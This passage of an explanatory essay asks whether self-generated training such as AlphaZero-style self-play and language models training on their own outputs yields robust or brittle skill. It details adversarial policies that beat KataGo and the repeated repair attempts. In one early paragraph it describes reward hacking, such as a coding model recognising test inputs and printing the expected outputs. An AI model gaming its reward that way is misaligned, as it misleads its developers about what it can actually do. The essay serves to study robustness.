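# Does self-generated training produce robust competence or hidden brittleness?

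## What self-generated training is, and what would make it brittle

Self-generated training is machine learning in which the learner, or a copy of it, produces the examples it learns from. The familiar case is a board-game program that improves by playing against itself. A newer one is a language model that writes problems, attempts them and trains on its attempts. In Go, self-generated training produced programs that are stronger than any human but lose to a simple trick. This weakness may be peculiar to Go, or systems trained this way may tend to have weaknesses that ordinary scores do not reveal.

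### Networks, samples and rewards

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples (the training data), compares its output with a target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to the target.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human-written text. To sample an answer from the model, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Because the draws are random, sixteen samples for one question can be sixteen different answers. Self-generated training depends on this variation, since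 some of the answers are usually better than others.

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a number (the reward), and the algorithm changes the learner's parameters so that high-reward actions become more likely. This requires a way to score the learner's actions, but nobody has to demonstrate the right ones.

### A loop with four steps

Most self-generated training repeats four steps: generate, judge, select and update. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the process slightly differently, with evaluation running alongside every stage, but its parts roughly match these steps. It helps to ask what comes from outside the learner at each step.

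The learner generates a game, a text, an answer or a problem. At this stage, the outside contribution is the starting model and whatever sets the task. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started their program AlphaZero from random parameters and gave it only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It then played both sides of every game. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started from a pretrained language model. They cut a collection of Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. This led to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over the generations.

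Next, a verifier, meaning anything that accepts, rejects or scores the learner's outputs, judges what the learner has produced. It may be exact, like a proof checker, or noisy, like a network trained to imitate human ratings, or it may be the learner itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound and call the others judges. The wider sense makes loops easier to compare, because all of these things play the same role. In AlphaZero's loop, the verifier is the rules of the game, which score a finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a language model on questions with known answers. A simple rule compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and for programming problems a compiler ran the model's code against test cases.

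A weak verifier makes reward hacking more likely, meaning that a model scores well on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. For example, a coding model might learn to recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models (networks that score answers) in reasoning training. It did use them for general helpfulness, which no rule can score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

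Then a rule selects which outputs the learner trains on. Shumailov and colleagues kept everything the model wrote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop in which a language model writes its own mathematics questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the question only if between three and seven of them matched the most common answer. Often the only outside contribution at this step is the rule, which people wrote.

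The update changes the parameters, and it needs little information to do so. In DeepSeek-AI's version, the model answers each question sixteen times, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which compares it with its fifteen siblings. Say four answers are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm makes the first kind likelier and the second kind rarer. If all sixteen are right, or all sixteen wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. That detail will matter below.

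The last loop, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses one language model as both a proposer, which writes small programming puzzles, and a solver, which attempts them. In one type of puzzle, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program to get the true output, and the solver has to predict that output.

| Loop | Starting model | Tasks | Solutions | Judgement |
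|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random parameters | External: the rules and opening position. The learner's own moves create every later position | Learner | External: the rules score each finished game |
| Generative model retrained on its own text, as in Shumailov and colleagues | External: pretrained on human text | External: passages of human text to continue | Learner | None for single texts. External for the base model, which the researchers picked by its score on human text |
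| Reinforcement learning with checked answers, as in DeepSeek-AI | External: pretrained on human text | External: a fixed set of questions | Learner | External: known answers and test cases |
| Language model that sets its own problems, as in Zhao and colleagues | External: pretrained on human text | Learner, as proposer. Python rejects programs that fail to run | Learner, as solver | External: Python runs the program |

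In every row, the learner supplies the solutions, but something external is also involved. "No external data" and "no external signal" are therefore different claims, though the literature often treats them as the same. AlphaZero comes closest to learning without data, but it still received an external signal at the end of every game, when the rules determined the result. "Zero data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* means that nobody supplied training problems or answers, but the model did not start from nothing or grade its own answers. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement likewise allows outside teachers, verifiers and reward models as long as the loop runs without people.

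Huang and colleagues dropped the Python check and used the solver's most common answer as the answer key, so after pretraining, nothing outside the model helps determine whether a particular answer is correct. In *J-Zero*, by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), the loop generates its own comparisons for training the judge, but the judge starts as a reward model that other researchers had trained, so the loop contains a good deal of outside information from the first step. Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals, with proof checkers at the top, then running code, then learned judges, and the model's own confidence or self-agreement at the bottom. Across the 1,250 papers they surveyed, improvement tends to be stronger where the signal ranks higher, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

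Even when the signal is perfect, a verifier scores only what the learner generates, a limit the table does not show. The rules of Go determine who won any finished game, but they provide no feedback on positions that never come up.

### Average case and worst case

In an invented example, an insurer uses a program to approve or reject claims. The program errs on 0.1% of ordinary claims, always because it approves any claim that lists two accidents on the same day. Its average-case performance, the success rate over claims as they normally arrive, is 99.9%. A tester who draws 1,000 claims at random has about a 37% chance of drawing none that the program gets wrong and reporting a perfect score. A fraudster who learns of the pattern lists two accidents on the same day in every claim and gets paid every time.

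Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases of kind $x$ and $s(x)$ the program's success rate on them. Average-case performance is $\sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$. Worst-case performance is $\min_x s(x)$, which here is zero. The fraudster changes only $p$, which is why the average can mislead about safety. A rival program that errs on 1% of claims, with errors scattered so that no claimant could deliberately trigger them, makes ten times as many errors on ordinary claims but is much harder to defraud.

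The two-accident claims are a blind spot, a class of situations in which a system that is strong on average fails reliably. Ability is robust if it holds up in new situations and under deliberate attack, and brittle if it does not, however high the average score. A blind spot can cause harm even without an attack. For example, $p$ would shift if the insurer started covering delivery fleets, whose drivers might well have two accidents in a day.

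Worst-case performance, taken literally, is too harsh a standard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program must have weak spots. They therefore tracked how much computation their attack took as well as how often it won. Robustness in practice is a matter of degree, and a reasonable measure is how much effort someone needs to find and trigger a failure.

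### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that self-generated practice should build more robust ability because it covers more situations than human data ever could. The obvious argument for this is volume. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own. According to Nature Asia, the training used 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

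There is also some evidence of breadth. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings through self-play. It then beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in a 100-game match from each opening. Self-play also helps correct the learner's mistakes, because its opponent is a copy of itself that can exploit them. Wang and colleagues, who set out to break such a program, expected easy exploits to be gone already for this reason. The optimistic view now has substantial financial backing. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that David Silver's startup has a $5 billion valuation and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

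The other hypothesis is that self-generated practice covers only the situations the learner already tends to reach. If one practice game in a billion reaches a certain kind of position, the learner has about a 1% chance of seeing it in ten million games. That frequency depends on how the learner plays. Once the network rates a line of play as poor, it visits that line less often and has fewer chances to find out whether the rating is right. An opponent can still choose that line. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its move choices to encourage exploration. The noise widens practice around the program's usual play, but it probably does little for positions that take a long run of odd moves to reach.

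Language-model loops have their own version of the problem, which comes from the select and update steps. If the model gets a question wrong in all sixteen attempts, every attempt has zero advantage, so training creates no pressure to fix a complete blind spot. Zhao and colleagues give their proposer no reward for a puzzle that the solver never solves, which steers practice away from such puzzles. The problem is worse in the loop of Huang and colleagues, where ten identical wrong answers look like perfect agreement and the filter discards the question as too easy.

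Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the optimistic essay, also criticizes synthetic data. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed call it "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. The two positions are compatible because experience, in Sutton's sense, comes from acting in the world, which can always produce a result the learner did not expect. A model's own text cannot do that unless something outside the model responds to it.

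If the first hypothesis is right, worst-case performance should improve along with the average. As training continues, attackers should need steadily more effort, and fixing one weakness should also fix similar ones. Systems should also cope with partners and opponents unlike themselves. If the second is right, systems should score well on average but still fail in ways that are easy to trigger and repeat. These failures should persist through more training of the same kind and shrink when someone adds the missing situations by hand. An attacker that beats the champion but loses to beginners would be especially telling evidence for the second hypothesis, because it cannot be winning through superior general skill.

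But finding a blind spot in a self-trained system does not show that self-generated training caused it. Neural networks trained on human-labelled pictures have many blind spots too, and small, deliberate changes to an image can fool even excellent classifiers. The fair comparison is with a system of similar average strength that learned from human data, and such experiments are rarer than attacks. Board games do rule out a faulty verifier, because the rules score every finished game correctly. A weakness in a Go program must therefore come from the network itself, the training algorithm or the games it generated to train on.

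## How self-play makes a strong player, and what it leaves untrained

Self-play is self-generated training in which a system plays against itself or its copies, or sets tasks for them. The standard method for board games dates from 2017, when Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which describes AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero uses nearly the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each game.

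### One round of training

The player consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a board position $s$ and outputs a policy $p$ and a value $v$. The policy is a probability for every possible move, 362 in Go (one for each point on the board and one for passing). The value is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Looking ahead is the job of the search, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, walks down the tree to a position the network has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and uses the new value to update the averages of all the moves along the path. On the way down it always takes the move $a$ with the highest

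$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found so far below the move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which the search tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability but few visits. Take $c=1$ and a position with 100 visits. Move A has probability 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.20, so its score is 0.26. Move B has probability 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.30, and the search tries B in the next simulation.

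When the simulations are finished, the share of visits each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, and the program picks its move from these. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result $z$. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the policy should match $\pi$, and the value should match $z$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

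$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Suppose the network forecast 0.3 for a player who then lost. The first term is $(-1-0.3)^2 = 1.69$, and training pulls the forecast down. If the search spent 80% of its visits on a move with a policy probability of 50%, the second term pulls that probability up towards 80%. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network before it could generate the self-play games. AlphaZero had no such test and always used the latest network.

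Each round tends to improve play because the search is much stronger than the network that guides it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Training the network to imitate the search gives the next search a better starting point.

Imitation alone could let the network's forecasts drift from the real game, since the search mostly averages those same forecasts. The game result $z$ ties them to the real game, and the rules also score any finished games the search reaches. This external signal enters the loop millions of times. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a successor, MuZero, works without predefined rules. It searches with a learned model of the game, but the results it learns from still come from the real game.

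### What the procedure achieved

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported AlphaZero's final results in 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
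| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | Won 61% of games against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before it started self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online. Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion. Training times for chess and shogi were short largely because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. Yamashita (2019) pointed out in a mailing-list post, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, that the Go figures differ from those in the 2017 preprint, which gave 34 hours and 21 million games.

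The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network with the same architecture on games between human experts. This network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random moves. The experiment did not test which of the two was easier to trick.

DeepMind tried to check AlphaZero's robustness. Besides the matches from common human openings, it arranged chess matches from the opening positions of a computer championship, against a newer Stockfish, and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won them all. These matches were good tests of breadth, but the opponents were all built to play well in general and none had trained specifically to beat AlphaZero, so the results still measure average-case performance.

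### The promise from game theory

There was a theoretical reason to hope for more. Chess, Go and rock-paper-scissors are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. When both players have the same options, an equilibrium strategy beats or ties every other strategy on average, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

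Exploitability measures how far a strategy $\sigma$ is from this ideal. Let $u(\tau,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to an opponent who plays $\tau$ against it, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_\tau u(\tau,\sigma) - V$$

where $V$ is the value of the game, meaning what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, $V = 0$. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. Now suppose the player chooses rock half the time and paper half the time. Against this mix, rock averages −0.5, scissors averages 0, and paper averages 0.5 because it wins half its games and draws the rest. The exploitability is the best of these, 0.5. Choosing each move a third of the time brings it down to zero.

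If a player's exploitability is zero, no opponent can profit against it, however strangely that opponent plays. Whether self-play moves exploitability towards zero depends on which past versions of itself the learner trains against. The table follows two learners that both start with rock. One always plays the best response to its latest move. The other plays the best response to all its past moves, and breaks ties by choosing the move it has played least.

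| Round | Answer to latest self | Exploitability | Answer to whole history | Exploitability of the history as a mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | Scissors | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 0.17 |

The learner that trains only against its latest version beats that version in every round but never becomes harder to beat. Training against all past versions is called fictitious play, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that it comes with guarantees in games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. When such a game is zero-sum, the mix of all the learner's past strategies approaches an equilibrium.

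AlphaZero does not meet the conditions for that guarantee. It trains by playing its latest network against itself, and each update makes a small improvement rather than finding a best response. DeepMind also entered a single final network in matches, whereas the guarantee covers the mix of all past versions. AlphaGo Zero did train on its most recent 500,000 games, which came from several versions of the network, but in each game a version played itself.

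Claims of equilibrium therefore need care. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that trained for five months on seven graphics processors without any search, and reports that it learns a Nash equilibrium policy. QZero reached roughly the level of AlphaGo, which lost 100 games out of 100 to AlphaGo Zero. A player of that level is far from unexploitable, so "equilibrium" is better read as the aim of the training than as its result.

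### Do cycles matter in real games?

Most games combine differences in overall skill, which usually decide a game of Go whatever the players' styles, with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the expected result between players $v$ and $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. In a transitive game, a learner that beats its latest self also beats all its earlier selves, so plain self-play works. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others.

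The AlphaGo Zero team reported smooth progress, without the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect. This is evidence against cycles among the program's own versions, but it doesn't rule out cycles that include players it never faced. Someone who had only seen rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. Elo ratings can't reveal such a cycle either, because they give each player a single number.

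The best argument for not worrying comes from Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling among players of that skill. On this view, cycles are very common among mediocre players but rare among the strongest, where the outcome depends mostly on skill.

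"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a wide middle, a range of skill containing very long cycles in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can place stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits before the game is decided. One can therefore construct players that send an identity number with their opening moves, decode the opponent's number, look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ players. But these players are weak, and no one would play in such an artificial way.

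The narrow top is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is experimental. For most of their nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds. The cyclic groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, although some remained among the strongest players. Their Go experiment used a 3×3 board. Even on a full board, I'd expect a sample of general-purpose players not to include an opponent built to beat one particular champion. Such an opponent, which human amateurs can beat, later defeated KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

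### Positions that never come up

A program can also have a weakness without any cycle among styles, because it has never practised the position. Under the search formula, a move that the network rates as poor can drop out of practice. Suppose the earlier example had a third move, C, with a policy probability of 0.001 and no visits. Its score would be 0.01. If move A keeps its average of 0.20, the search will not try C until the position has had about 40,000 visits, but AlphaZero used only 800 simulations per move in training. Training then matches the policy to the visit counts, which lowers C's probability further, so the program would not discover C even if it were the winning move.

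The added noise partly counteracts this. AlphaGo Zero gives random noise a 25% weight in the policy, but only for the move it is about to play, not for replies further down the search tree. After the first 30 moves, it plays whichever move has the most visits, so it will play an odd move introduced by the noise only if that move looks good fairly quickly. If each odd move had a 1% chance of being played, a line that needs six of them would occur about once in $10^{12}$ games. AlphaZero's largest run had $1.4 \times 10^8$ games.

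AlphaGo Zero did learn ladders through self-play, but late. A ladder is a chase in Go in which one player threatens to capture a group of stones, the other extends it by one stone, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. Each step is simple, but the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. Human beginners learn ladders among their first lessons. After 19 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games already showed the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory, yet Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that it understood ladders only much later. Self-play evidently doesn't learn things in the order that people find easiest. Ladders come up all the time in ordinary Go, so the program had plenty of chances to correct its mistakes, which it would not get with a rarer pattern.

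### The chess puzzle experiment

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested directly whether missing practice was the problem. They collected chess positions that confuse engines, though people can solve many of them. Their Challenge set has 15 puzzles that require several correct moves in a row (the reported percentages fit 17 puzzles better). Their Penrose set has 53 positions, including fortresses, where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. It is named after a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose in which White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. AlphaZero's network evaluated that position as a win for White, and its search then changed the evaluation to a loss.

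For these experiments they used a faster training set-up, which produces a considerably weaker AlphaZero, and gave the program a million simulations per position. After ordinary self-play, it solved 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set. They then retrained it with some self-play games starting from the puzzle positions. They did not supply solutions, so the program still had to find the right moves by trial and error. After retraining, it solved 76.47% of the Challenge set and 96.23% of the Penrose set.

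The network's size, the learning rule and the source of the rewards were the same in both cases, and the main difference was where the games started. This is good evidence that the original failures came from which positions the program practised, not from a limit on what the network could learn. Some of the remaining failures had a similar cause. Starting games from intermediate positions in the puzzles raised the Challenge score to 88.23%, and choosing moves more randomly raised it to 94.11%, leaving one puzzle unsolved.

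These scores come from the same positions the program had practised on, so they show that it could learn the answers but not that it had learned a general idea. Zahavy and colleagues also tested it on unseen positions. When they trained it on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the rest, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one, the rate was 11.76%. The optimistic hypothesis predicts that fixing one weakness will fix similar ones. At least in this case, that took a good number of varied examples, because a single example taught the program very little about even a related position.

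The low starting scores are limited evidence of brittleness, for two reasons. People chose these positions because they fool computers, so the scores don't measure how common such positions are. Failing a puzzle also doesn't necessarily make AlphaZero exploitable, because an opponent would have to steer it into that position from the start of a game, and AlphaZero's own moves may make that impossible.

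Zahavy and colleagues also tried to widen coverage without hand-picked positions. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input indicating which player is moving. One player is rewarded only for winning. The other nine also earn a bonus for reaching positions where the pieces are placed differently than in their teammates' games. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

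In matches from 74 deliberately unbalanced openings, the player without the bonus was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. The lead grew to 50 points when the researchers chose a player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening. More elaborate ways of pairing opponents during training brought no substantial gain, and the researchers suggest this may be because chess is a transitive game. The result is consistent with coverage being the larger problem in chess, though varied opponents may matter more elsewhere.

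On puzzles, the benefit was uneven. Using a rule that chose one member's answer without access to the solution, the team solved about 9% more than its best-trained single player on a collection of 200 hard positions from computer-chess enthusiasts. It solved no more on the Challenge set and slightly fewer on the Penrose set, though the Penrose difference was within the margin of error. When the team got credit if any member found the answer, it solved about 11% more of the Challenge set. Some members had therefore found solutions that the rule didn't choose, because the members' own evaluations were not reliable enough to identify them.

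## How superhuman Go programs were beaten, and why the defences failed

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 512 visits per move it is more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human. They trained two programs that lose to beginners but, under certain conditions, beat KataGo almost every time.

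### Training an opponent for one program

Both are adversarial policies, agents trained only to beat one fixed opponent by legal play. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, so that it could not learn from its losses. The adversary could place stones or pass. It could also run the victim's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

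The training adapts self-play to an opponent that is not a copy of the learner. The adversary learns only from positions where it was its own turn, because training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the victim. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the learner's network to predict the other side's replies. The adversary's search instead draws a move from the victim's policy network whenever it is the victim's turn in the search tree.

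Suppose a trap works only if the victim plays a bad reply. An ordinary search soon finds the good reply and stops exploring the trap. But if the search samples replies from the victim's own network, and that network gives the bad reply a probability of 90%, about nine in ten simulations will follow it and the trap will get a high value.

This shortcut treats the victim as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of those points, but that multiplies the computation by the number of victim visits, so the researchers mostly used the shortcut.

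The adversary starts from random parameters and would lose nearly every game against a full-strength victim, so the researchers trained it against progressively stronger ones. In the main attack, the first victim was an early version of KataGo playing without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the newest network, it faced that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

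### The passing trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments mostly omit that step and score the board as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones.

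The first adversary takes one corner and scatters stones around the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo's network rates the game as won, and KataGo passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts towards its score, but the stray stones keep much of KataGo's larger area from counting. KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing those stones.

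This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The loss looks like a technicality because human players would have given KataGo the game, but Wang and colleagues answer that it lost under rules it had trained on, and that they had switched off the features that make it follow human conventions. The weakness was shallow, though, since the trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games when KataGo was hard-coded not to pass early.

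The ban also created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to steer the patched program into such positions.

### The ring

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, the new adversary found a much deeper weakness. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it, so a group with few liberties is in danger.

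The adversary first builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly builds a second, looser line around the ring, fills in the ring's liberties, and captures the whole ring at once. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows eight sample wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits, seven of them by more than 100 points.

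Wang and colleagues analysed one game move by move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group around move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

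| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | Original | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | Original | 72% of 50 games |

The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%, but that much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% as much won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

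More search helps KataGo. In ten positions where KataGo had made its losing move against an earlier, weaker adversary, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But the final adversary learned to set its traps more moves in advance. In five positions from games this adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### Who can beat whom

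One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The ring adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about novice level. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. Even so, the results form a cycle in which KataGo beats novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In the spinning-top picture of games, such cycles should be rare among the strongest players.

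The adversary also won games against two superhuman programs it had never trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Wang's team pointed out in a comment under the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that even a 3.5% win rate against the world's best player would place someone in the top 250.

People did much better than the adversary against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, learned the method from the adversary's game records, then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese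 program FineArt.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result by attacking a private replica of AlphaZero with much the same method. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to KataGo's code. The result is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because nobody had tested the replica against people. Wang and colleagues' indirect estimates of its strength range from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human.

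### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from Pelrine's wins that if a strong amateur can reliably beat the best programs, they are not superhuman. One commenter objected that a computer had found the strategy using a lot of computation, and people were only carrying it out. The essayist replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins.

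KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it plays ordinary games far better than any person, which nobody in the exchange disputes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter standard. A system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over in time would save the ring of stones.

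KataGo was also at a disadvantage because its network was frozen and could not learn from its losses. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would watch for the next one.

### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting some of KataGo's self-play training games from positions with a ring attack already under way. These were about 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Wu picked the first positions by hand from the adversary's games, much as DeepMind started some of AlphaZero's practice games from chess puzzles.

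The repair worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 400 games against a May 2023 network playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later networks. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training as in May, and the original adversary no longer won any games. Further training brought the adversary's win rate back up to 92%. It did less well when KataGo searched more, winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The new adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which may mean that KataGo's training had left it fewer ways to win.

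They also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a place where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the capture can revive one of the adversary's dead groups.

This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which that network becomes superhuman. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves. The researchers' page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24, but it lost because of two gifts, at moves 344 and 366. The attack quickly becomes less effective above 1,024 visits.

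In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to training. By May, the December ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. But Tseng and colleagues soon trained another adversary, which builds a larger ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

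Wu's repair used a few examples, mostly from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version. They trained the 2022 KataGo network until it reliably beat the original ring adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and alternated these steps for nine rounds. In each defence phase, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were self-play to maintain general strength.

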